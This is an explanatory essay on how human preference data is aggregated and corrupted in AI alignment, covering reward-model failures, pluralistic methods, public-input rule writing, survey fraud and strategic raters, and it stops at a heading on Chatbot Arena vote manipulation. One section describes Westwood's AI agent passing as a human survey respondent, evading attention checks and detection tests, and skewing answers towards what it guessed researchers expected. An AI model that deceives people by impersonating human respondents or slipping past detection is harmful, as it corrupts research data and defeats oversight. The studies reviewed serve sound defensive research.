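More surprisingly, a reward model can violate a unanimous preference. This can happen because the model has to score answers that nobody has rated, and it does so by scoring features that answers share. Ge and colleagues study a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Suppose the features are bluntness and accuracy. Raters split 55–45 in favour of bluntness, and all of them prefer the more accurate of two equally blunt answers.

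In one comparison, the first answer is 1 unit blunter and just as accurate. In another, the first answer is 2 units blunter and 1 unit more accurate. Raters care much more about tone, so they split 55–45 both times. The Bradley–Terry formula calls for a score gap of 0.2 when the vote is 55–45:

1 × bluntness weight = 0.2

2 × bluntness weight + 1 × accuracy weight = 0.2

The only solution gives accuracy a weight of −0.2. If the data contain many comparisons like these and few between equally blunt answers, the reward model will learn to give a higher score to the less accurate of two equally blunt answers, even though every rater wants the more accurate one.

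Ge and colleagues prove that such failures are possible for a broad class of training objectives, including the usual one. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say that correcting it establishes the result. They also cite Hollender and Kraiczy, who show that some more flexible formulas fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that well-balanced comparisons can prevent violations of unanimous preferences, but not of majority ones.

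Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the places in the ranking one at a time, starting with the answers that win the most majority contests, and skips any answer that the reward model couldn't put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that a weighted sum of the features can reproduce each rater's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by letting each answer's score deviate from the weighted sum, while keeping the total deviation as small as possible. The deviations don't help score new answers, so only the weighted sum is usable in practice. On a real dataset with labels from individual raters, the weighted sum still produced about 16% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

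These theorems show that failures can occur, but not how often. Real reward models also learn their own features during training, which gives them more freedom than a weighted sum of fixed features. Nasipuri and colleagues' experiment suggests that violations arise in real data, but it doesn't show how much they affect a finished chatbot.

### Predicting a range of scores

One response to hidden context is to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each answer, and calculates the probability that a person prefers A to B as:

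P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference into a probability much as the Bradley–Terry formula does. The spread lets the model represent a polarising answer, which may win about half its comparisons against strong and weak rivals alike. No single score can reproduce that pattern. Another version divides the scale into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each. Developers can use either version on comparisons that don't record who made each judgement.

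The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They hid this difference from the reward models. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. They also measured how often each model's scores matched human raters' choices of the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

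| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, both kinds | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, pessimistic score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed steps, both kinds | 32.1% | 66.2% |
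| Fixed steps, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range improved safety. A harmful but useful answer has a wide range, so this pessimistic score is low. Predicting a range did not improve safety by itself, since both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did before pessimistic scoring was applied.

This is another aggregation rule, and it gives the harshest critics something close to a veto. That is attractive when the critics object to instructions for a crime, but it could reject the blunt critique of the short story that most people prefer. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

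The same models can indicate how much hidden context a dataset contains. In the mean-and-spread version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer can tell from such a drop that the data is missing information, but not what that information is.

### Modelling groups and individuals

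To find out who disagrees, a developer needs an identifier for each rater and enough judgements from each to reveal a pattern. Community Alignment meets both conditions, but Chatbot Arena's public votes don't. With both, the developer can train a reward model for each group of raters, or one model that takes information about the rater as an input.

Raters can be grouped by their values instead of their demographics. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, used language models to turn a rater's past judgements into a written description of their values. These descriptions kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the judgements. Clusters of raters based on the descriptions predicted their judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did. This fits the earlier evidence that age and race are weak predictors of what a particular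 person wants. Another advantage of written descriptions is that raters can read them and object.

Better predictions don't resolve the conflict, however. Suppose people who like bluntness rate the blunt critique 9 out of 10 and the gentle one 4, while the others rate them 3 and 5. Weighted by group size, the blunt critique averages 6.3 and the gentle one about 4.5. A developer who wants the highest average would choose the blunt critique. One who wants to do as well as possible for the least satisfied group would choose the gentle one, because its lowest rating is 4 instead of 3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions MaxMin-RLHF, a method of the second kind, and says such alternatives make the aggregation rule more explicit. Maximizing the lowest group rating protects minorities, but it also lets a very small group overrule everyone else if that group dislikes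 the popular answer enough.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the developer decide who should have a say on each subject. A model learns to predict how each rater in the data would judge a new item. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system draws matching raters, predicts their verdicts and combines them. Suppose 80% of the minority targeted by a comment would call it hateful, compared with 30% of other people. On average, a jury of twelve would cast about 4 votes for "hateful" if it included one member of the minority, and between 6 and 7 if it included six.

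The choice of jury can therefore decide the outcome, and the developer has to justify that choice. An advantage is that the choice is visible, whereas in an ordinary reward model it depends on who happened to sign up as a rater. The jurors' votes are still predictions, so the method is limited by the quality of the data on the people the jurors are meant to represent.

### Mixtures and personalisation

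A chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to win as many votes as it can against any rival, without giving each answer a single score. With Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, each option loses to another, so the model would ideally give B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. That mixture gets at least half the votes, on average, against any of the three. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that Nash learning, like RLHF, has a natural counterpart in voting theory. The counterpart of Nash learning is a rule called maximal lotteries.

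Nash learning needs no information about individual raters, and a near-copy like C can't change its result for the short story. But that result is the blunt critique every time, since that answer beats both rivals. Nash learning mixes answers when majorities contradict one another, which doesn't help a consistent minority of 45%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that some of the work linking these methods to social choice is still in preprint.

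Personalisation serves minorities better in cases like this. If each user can choose between a blunt and a gentle editor, the developer doesn't need to combine their judgements, because nobody else has to read the answer. The college chatbot could ask about a student's income before deciding whether to mention the Pell Grant. The developer needs either a stated preference or a history of interactions from each user, so new users still get the default.

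Personalisation is less suitable when an answer affects somebody else or the user prefers a falsehood. Maria's brother has an interest in whether a chatbot helps her hurt him, but he isn't the user. A personalised assistant therefore needs limits that apply to everyone, and people disagree about those limits too.

### Majority votes and preserved disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, compared simple ways of handling disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers that a model without safety filtering gave to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities, and the raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers.

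The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers. The table shows the average change from the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
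| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. But averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping them all, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed or how strongly. The result supports using every rater's judgement, but it is weaker evidence for preserving the disagreement itself.

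The amount of data may also have mattered. Unless the researchers equalised the datasets, training used 5,475 ratings when every rating was kept, 1,761 when each answer had one rating, and only about 260 when full agreement was required. This could explain much of the poor result for full agreement, but not why averaging beat using a single rater's rating, since both leave one rating per answer.

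In another test, the researchers converted participants' five-point ratings into three-point and binary versions, leaving neutral ratings out of the binary one. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, the three-point version by 0.225 and the binary version by 0.198, so the full scale was about 22% more effective than the binary one. The experiment therefore shows the effect of discarding detail that people have already given. A developer who asked for a yes or no from the start might get different answers, or more of them for the same money.

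The main difficulty is that success was measured with GPT-4o-mini's scores. These agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time, but the participants themselves disagreed about what was toxic. Men, for example, rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. A method that moves a model closer to one judge's idea of low toxicity may be safer, but the scores can't show whether it is fairer to the people who disagreed. Ali and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample underrepresented conservatives and older people and covered only two Western countries.

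Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's ratings did. The difference between keeping every rating and majority voting was more than twice as large, at 0.084, so how a developer processes the ratings can matter more than which of these groups supplies them.

### Turning public input into written rules

Developers can also ask the public about the rules a model should follow. Constitutional AI trains a model on written principles, and Conitzer and colleagues quote its creators as saying they chose the original principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way". In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried a more public process, Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals using Polis, an online tool that groups participants by how they vote. The organisers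 looked for statements that had support across the groups, edited them into a constitution, and trained a model on it.

In August 2025, OpenAI used the study behind the CoVal dataset to revise its Model Spec. Participants ranked answers without having to read the Spec. To compare their rankings with it, OpenAI instructed a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

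That 80% is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranking model had previously trained on human preference data. The model may have interpreted vague rules in ways people tend to like, which would raise the agreement rate. An average of 80% could also mean that everyone disagrees with a fifth of the rankings, or that a fifth of people disagree with nearly all of them.

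OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in people's rankings and explanations, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher can't read millions of people's responses.

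Some proposals clarified wording that already matched what participants wanted, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others to work already planned, and set aside others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec, especially those that apply across its whole platform.

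OpenAI made these decisions through an internal review. The reviewers considered participants' preferences along with safety policy, product changes already under way, and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. They also considered wider risks, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion.

### Do such exercises confer legitimacy?

A rule is legitimate if people who dislike it still have good reason to accept it because the procedure behind it was fair. OpenAI says increasing legitimacy was one of its main goals. Conitzer and colleagues expect broader participation to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to make developers less likely to overlook something important.

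Both exercises were better than having a few employees write the rules alone. The companies learned where the public disagreed with them, and OpenAI published its data so that others could challenge its conclusions. But nobody elected the participants or otherwise authorised them to speak for other users. OpenAI's participants were a small, selective sample of the people affected by ChatGPT. OpenAI also chose the prompts, wrote the proposals and made the final decisions. Participants never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether the company had understood their views. OpenAI lists most of these limitations and adds that an automated process may not be legitimate enough because people find it harder to interpret.

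The company can reply that a public vote shouldn't settle everything. A majority might favour a rule that endangers a minority, and participants can't see all the risks that a safety team can. This is a good reason for a company to keep some power to reject proposals, but also to state the grounds for rejection in advance and publish them in each case. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell a safety objection from a commercial one.

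Both exercises also concentrated on points of agreement. Collective Constitutional AI looked for support across groups, and OpenAI says its changes focused on preferences participants shared. This is a sensible way to find rules most people can accept, but it leaves open what a model should do when people firmly disagree. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone in such cases, and suggests it might eventually offer several defaults.

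These exercises are best described as consultations, because they provide evidence about which rules people would accept but leave the company with the authority to decide. A company that wanted to share that authority could use methods Conitzer and colleagues suggest for choosing who gives feedback, such as a citizens' assembly that resembles the wider population, or representatives elected by the people affected. The company and the people chosen would also have to agree on a voting rule before anyone saw the votes, because A, B or C can win with the same 23 ballots, depending on the rule.

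## How do unrepresentative, careless or automated contributors distort the data?

Even a fair aggregation rule gives the wrong result if some of the public never took part, or if some votes came from computer programs or from people who didn't read the question. These contributors distort the data, even if they aren't trying to influence the system, because their answers differ from the ones the developer meant to collect.

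### Weighting a skewed sample

Suppose people over 50 make up half of a chatbot's users but only 20% of its raters. If 40% of the older raters and 80% of the younger ones prefer answer A to answer B, the raw result is 72% for A (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80%).

The usual correction weights each vote by the population share of the rater's group divided by that group's share of the sample. Each older rater then counts 2.5 times (50/20) and each younger one 0.625 times (50/80), and the result falls to 60%. A developer can do the same in training by multiplying the penalty for each comparison by the rater's weight. If these were the only votes on the pair, the Bradley–Terry score gap would shrink from 0.94 to 0.41.

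Weighting makes the result somewhat less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. By a standard formula, 1,000 votes with these weights give about the same precision as 640 from a representative sample. The developer also has to know which group each rater belongs to, so the method can't be used on Chatbot Arena's public votes.

A bigger problem is that older people who sign up to rate chatbots may differ from older people who don't. Suppose support for A is 80% among both older and younger users, but only 40% among the few older users who became raters. The raw result of 72% was then 8 points too low, and the weighted result of 60% is 20 points too low, because weighting multiplied the influence of these unusual raters. Recruiting ten times as many older raters through the same website would give the same answer with a smaller margin of error.

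Weighting by another characteristic, such as how often people use chatbots, would help if it explained the difference, but the developer would need data on it for both the raters and the population. PRISM showed that the choice of participants can change which model ranks first, so these errors can affect decisions.

### Whose opinions do the models favour?

Researchers can also look for skew in finished models. In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced a test for this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took questions from Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and compared a model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups. For a question with ordered answers, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the score is:

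alignment = 1 − (average number of steps between the two sets of answers) / (number of possible answers − 1)

If a model's answers to a four-option question would have to move one step on average to match a group's, the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied this test to seven open reward models from 2023. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages. Alignment with people in general depended mostly on the model, and ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on questions from PRISM. But the order of groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar across models (an average correlation of 0.67). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and poorly matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

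This is weak evidence about who rated the training data, since a reward model also inherits tendencies from the language model it was built on. Converting scores into percentages may also affect the result, because a reward model that gives every option a similar score will best match whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group's opinions.

Later language models show small differences between groups. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tested five models on the same kind of questions, and their average alignment was 85.1 out of 100 for people aged 18 to 29 and 82.7 for people over 65. The figures were 92.5 and 92.1 for Claude 3.5, and 68.9 and 62.1 for OLMo 2 7B, a much smaller model. Alignment again varied far more between models than between groups, though all five models have since been superseded.

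### Random and one-sided errors

Sampling the right people doesn't help if they answer carelessly. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, but 16% of the respondents click at random. The survey will report:

0.84 × 70% + 0.16 × 50% = 66.8%

If that 16% all pick B instead, the reported figure drops to 58.8% (0.84 × 70%). Collecting more data doesn't correct either error. The margin of error around 66.8% is about 3 points with 1,000 respondents and about 0.3 points with 100,000, so the larger survey only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong figure.

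Random answers pull a result towards 50% but can't reverse it, and a developer who knows how common they are can correct for them. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, described earlier, is one such correction. One-sided answers can reverse a result if there are enough of them, and a narrow majority takes fewer. If 70% of the other respondents prefer an option, it loses its majority once about 29% of all respondents automatically pick the alternative. If 52% prefer it, 4% is enough.

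Good survey design can turn systematic error into random error. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer biases the results toward one option if that option is always on the left, but adds only random error if the site shuffles the answers.

Even random errors can badly distort estimates of rare behaviour. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2020 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that seemed to show Americans drinking bleach to prevent Covid-19. Attempts to replicate it found serious problems with the data. If nobody had drunk bleach but 5% of respondents had clicked yes or no at random, the survey would have put the figure at 2.5%. A chatbot developer would face the same problem when trying to find out whether 2% of users want something dangerous.

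The article also describes research by Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, and his colleagues on Amazon Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor answers. When they showed these respondents pictures of objects whose names differ between countries, 96% gave the Indian English name, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The respondents also said yes more often than no, perhaps to qualify for more surveys, so their errors were partly one-sided. When the researchers invited suspicious respondents to video interviews, they found real people, many of whom spoke little English and were answering American surveys for money. This work dates from 2018 to 2023, so most of it came before AI systems could fill in a survey by themselves.

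### Westwood's synthetic respondent

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI agent could pass as a careful human respondent. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model. Westwood gave it a randomly drawn identity with an age, education, income and home state, and the agent kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent with earlier ones.

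The agent faced 20 attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads the instructions should get right. It answered each one 300 times with different identities and made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Westwood also set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, and the agent declined 97.7% of them. Its main error was naming 74.8% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

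Completing a survey with an automated agent cost about 5 cents, while a typical survey pays $1.50. That gives people a reason to use such agents even if they don't care what the survey finds.

The agent's errors weren't random either. Westwood used the agent to repeat an experiment on whether people are more willing to support a military strike against a country that isn't a democracy. In an earlier study, 50% of people supported striking a non-democracy and 41% supported striking a democracy. The agent's figures were 57% and 23%. Nobody had told it to favour either result, but it guessed the purpose of the study most of the time, so it may have given the answers it inferred the researchers expected.

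*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that Westwood confuses three things: a person who gets help from a language model, an agent that completes a survey it is given, and an agent that remains in a managed panel for months. Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent in a panel would also need a believable account history and would have to get past checks that compare its behaviour across many surveys. Litman also considers the third much harder than the second.

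Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code. He writes in his manuscript that he published the analysis code and withheld only the scripts that submit answers to a survey site, to prevent misuse. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply by Rothschild and colleagues in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their central distinction is still sound, and Westwood doesn't claim that synthetic respondents dominate online panels.

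### How common are automated respondents?

Prolific funded a study that tried to measure how many online survey responses are automated. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the preprint reported that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies were probably automated, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. A later abstract of the preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, describes the sources as 13 groups of respondents from 10 platforms. It puts the automated share at 11–16% for Mechanical Turk and at most 1% for every other platform.

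The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots given the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers therefore think most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. They conclude that differences in quality between human respondents matter several times more than AI agents do.

Prolific has a financial interest in that conclusion, because it sells access to the kind of panel that performed best. Two of the authors work there, although the academic authors said the company hadn't paid them. Prolific also owns the detection tool and hasn't let outside researchers examine it. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, says this makes its claims impossible to verify.

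In a test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But one of the five agents was Prolific's own, and the test doesn't measure how many unfamiliar agents would get past the tool. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, so its figures may not apply to new accounts.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran a more open check in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely failed, then used them on seven online platforms.

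| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

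Both studies found that Mechanical Turk is much worse than Prolific. Prolific's failure rate wasn't significantly different from that of people tested in person. Failing a test doesn't prove that an automated agent took part, since a person who pastes in an answer can fail too.

The flagged responses also raised the average rating that Mechanical Turk respondents gave when asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which wasn't significantly different from the in-person figure.

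Agents that might evade the tests are harder to count. The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were. One designer who knew all of them built an agent that the researchers never caught, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Anyone using such an agent to earn the fee would lose money, though the price could fall.

Researchers can also mistake human participants for AI agents. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) reported signs of AI in the reaction times of several of their 39 Prolific participants. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that those signs weren't enough to establish that bots were present.

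### Workers who ask a language model

A real person with a verified account may still hand the work to a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise a research abstract. A follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), put the figure at around 30%. Prolific staff helped write that paper, which makes its unflattering result more credible.

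The follow-up also randomly assigned 720 workers to different instructions and obstacles. With no restrictions, the estimated rate of language model use was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers asked people directly not to use a language model and showed the text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking people to use their own words had almost no effect. The suspected AI summaries kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones (40% against 31%), but they were much more alike, which made them worse evidence of how people summarise.

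Language models have improved greatly since then, and it has become easier to use them without copying anything. TechRound describes a 2024 survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used AI to answer survey questions. In a pilot study reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though some may only have been moving their own text.

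For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen AI-generated ones. The most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, neither of which proves AI use. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers without marking them. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

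These studies mostly concern writing, and their rates may not apply to raters who choose between two answers. Choosing honestly takes less effort than writing, but a click contains no text that could reveal the use of a chatbot. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters judge for themselves and split evenly between a long answer and a short one, while the other 30 ask the same chatbot, which prefers the long one. The long answer wins by 65 to 35, and the developer has paid 30 people human wages for AI judgements that cost less than a cent each. Because those 30 always agree with one another, the Dawid–Skene method could also wrongly rate them as reliable.

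*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect contributors who copy their labels from a language model. The developer gets labels from a model and compares contributors' answers on questions to which the model gave the same label. Contributors who did the work will still tend to agree about which of those labels are wrong, while those who copied the model all gave the same label, so their answers show no further agreement. The method seems better suited to factual labels than to taste, because honest raters with purely personal tastes may also show little further agreement.

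Language models can influence labels even when a developer permits their use. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, which moved the supposedly human labels towards the model's answers. The suggestions didn't save any time. A developer who tested the same model against those labels would overestimate its accuracy.

### What verification costs, and whom it excludes

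Developers can make false answers rarer, but each safeguard also puts off or rejects some genuine people.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Who may be left out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | A fee for each check, and storage of sensitive documents | People without suitable documents, or who fear exposure | A verified person who hands the task to a chatbot |
| Vetted panels | Higher prices for each respondent | Newcomers, and people with a few bad reviews | Experienced respondents who have learned to pass the checks |
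| Live interviews | Staff time | People without privacy, a camera or a free hour | Little, though people may be less frank |
| Provenance records (logs of how someone produced each answer) | Software, and monitoring of workers | People who type unusually or use dictation | Agents that imitate human behaviour well |

CloudResearch requires anyone who joins its Connect panel to provide a government identity document and a matching selfie, which makes it harder to create thousands of accounts. Westwood points out that this check can't show who completes the survey afterwards, and that it raises privacy concerns on sensitive subjects. For example, one PRISM participant wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, and might not have done so after uploading an identity document.

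Vetted panels may be cheaper than they look. Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, says that respondents who met a 90% quality threshold cost $8.26 each on panels like his and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell respondents from many sources. He has a commercial interest in this comparison, but if only one cheap response in ten is usable, each usable one does cost ten times the advertised price. Westwood wants panel companies to disclose how often they recheck identities, how many surveys each respondent takes, and how many quality checks each has failed.

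Researchers can also choose people from a list of addresses, so that nobody can volunteer. Pew Research Center, which recruits this way, says AI-faked answers threaten surveys that anyone can sign up for, but not its own. This method is slower, and some of the people chosen will still refuse.

Live interviews give the strongest assurance, according to Rilla and colleagues, but interviewing 1,000 people for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of staff time. Interviews suit a small study better than a dataset of 200,000 comparisons.

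Provenance records, which can include workers' own accounts of any AI help, let a developer remove doubtful answers later. Measures to prevent AI use can make these records less informative. For example, if a site blocks pasting, fewer workers will use a chatbot, but the developer loses one of the clearest signs that a worker used one.

When cheating is rare, a larger share of the people flagged for it are innocent. Suppose the five tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people. Prolific's 6% failure rate would then mean that about 3.7% of its respondents were agents, and that nearly two in five of those flagged were innocent. On Mechanical Turk, only about one in 28 would be. If a company withheld pay from everyone who failed, honest workers would therefore make up a larger share of those unpaid on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk. Harder test questions may also screen out people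 with less education or those answering in a second language.

Safeguards can increase the total error. For example, if a chatbot has equal numbers of older and younger users, and 40% of the older users and 80% of the younger ones prefer A, the true figure is 60%. If the sample has the right mix of ages but 10% of the answers are random, the result is 59%. If an identity check then removes every random answer but also drives away half the older raters, older people make up a third of the sample and the result is 66.7%. The error has grown from 1 point to nearly 7. Weighting would correct this only if the older people who stayed had the same preferences as those who left.

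A developer can find out by paying to interview a smaller sample of people live, chosen by address, using the same questions. About 1,000 people would be enough to estimate the 60% to within 3 points and expose the error in the larger dataset. The comparison would also show whether the identity check had done more harm than the false answers.

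## Can contributors deliberately steer a system through the data, and what limits them?

Contributors who care about the result can distort the data on purpose, whereas the distortion from careless raters and survey bots isn't aimed at any particular result. The mildest form of deliberate distortion is exaggerating a sincere opinion.

Suppose four people score an answer 6, 6, 7 and 7 out of 10, and a fifth thinks it deserves 4. If everyone is honest, the mean is 6.0. To bring it closer to 4, the fifth person reports 0, which lowers the mean to 5.2. If the developer uses the median (the middle score), the result is 6 either way. The fifth person could change the median only by reporting a score above 6, which would move it further from 4, so they have no reason to lie.

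The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far each score is from the middle, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect strong feelings that are sincere. If three people score one answer 6 and two honestly score it 0, its median is 6 and its mean is 3.6. If all five score another answer 5, a developer who uses the median will still choose the first answer, which two of the five strongly dislike.

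### Misreporting preferences

Raters who only choose between answers can't exaggerate a score, but they can vote against their own preferences. In the earlier short-story example, 55 of 100 raters liked the blunt critique best, but the gentle one won because everyone preferred it to a copy of itself with a repeated paragraph. If 36 of those 55 raters falsely said they preferred the repetitive copy to the gentle critique, the gentle critique's total would fall from 1.45 to 1.09, and the blunt one would win with 1.10, even if they answered every comparison involving the blunt critique honestly.

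A method is strategyproof if no contributor can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied whether RLHF can have this property in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In their model, a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features. The developer estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons and tries to maximise the average benefit to all raters.

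One of their proofs uses an example with two raters, which can be put in terms of detail and warmth. The first rater cares only about detail, and the second only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins because its total value is 1 and B's is 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A seems to be worth nothing to them. A's total drops to 0.5, so B wins. The first rater now gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing.

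Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate two existing methods for combining diverse preferences, one of which is MaxMin-RLHF. With the other method, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care a lot about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

Making a method fully strategyproof, so that no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, can also greatly reduce how well it serves raters. With k raters, any such method will provably in some cases deliver no more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof relies on a theorem from voting theory, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. In the first case everyone else may be unhappy, and in the second both options may be bad. Collecting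 more data doesn't help. This is a worst-case result, so developers can't use it to estimate how much accuracy a typical project would lose.

Their own method makes lying nearly useless, though not entirely. It takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. This works only if the system can vary each feature independently of the others. In the example with A and B it can't, because more detail means less warmth. When it can, the limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks as the raters make more comparisons, and halves when the number of comparisons quadruples.

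The method also has a limit on how far its result falls short of the best one. With k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater, and leaving out constants and smaller factors, the limit is:

shortfall = √(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The first term is the shortfall caused by using medians instead of means. It shrinks as raters are added, but this relies on the median being close to the mean, which is doubtful when a minority has strong feelings. The second term comes from errors in estimating each person's weights, and it grows with the number of raters. If that number doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the term the same. The method is therefore better suited to a small team of contractors who each judge thousands of answers than to a website where each visitor votes only a few times. These are theoretical guarantees, and the actual shortfall could be much smaller.

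### Vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena

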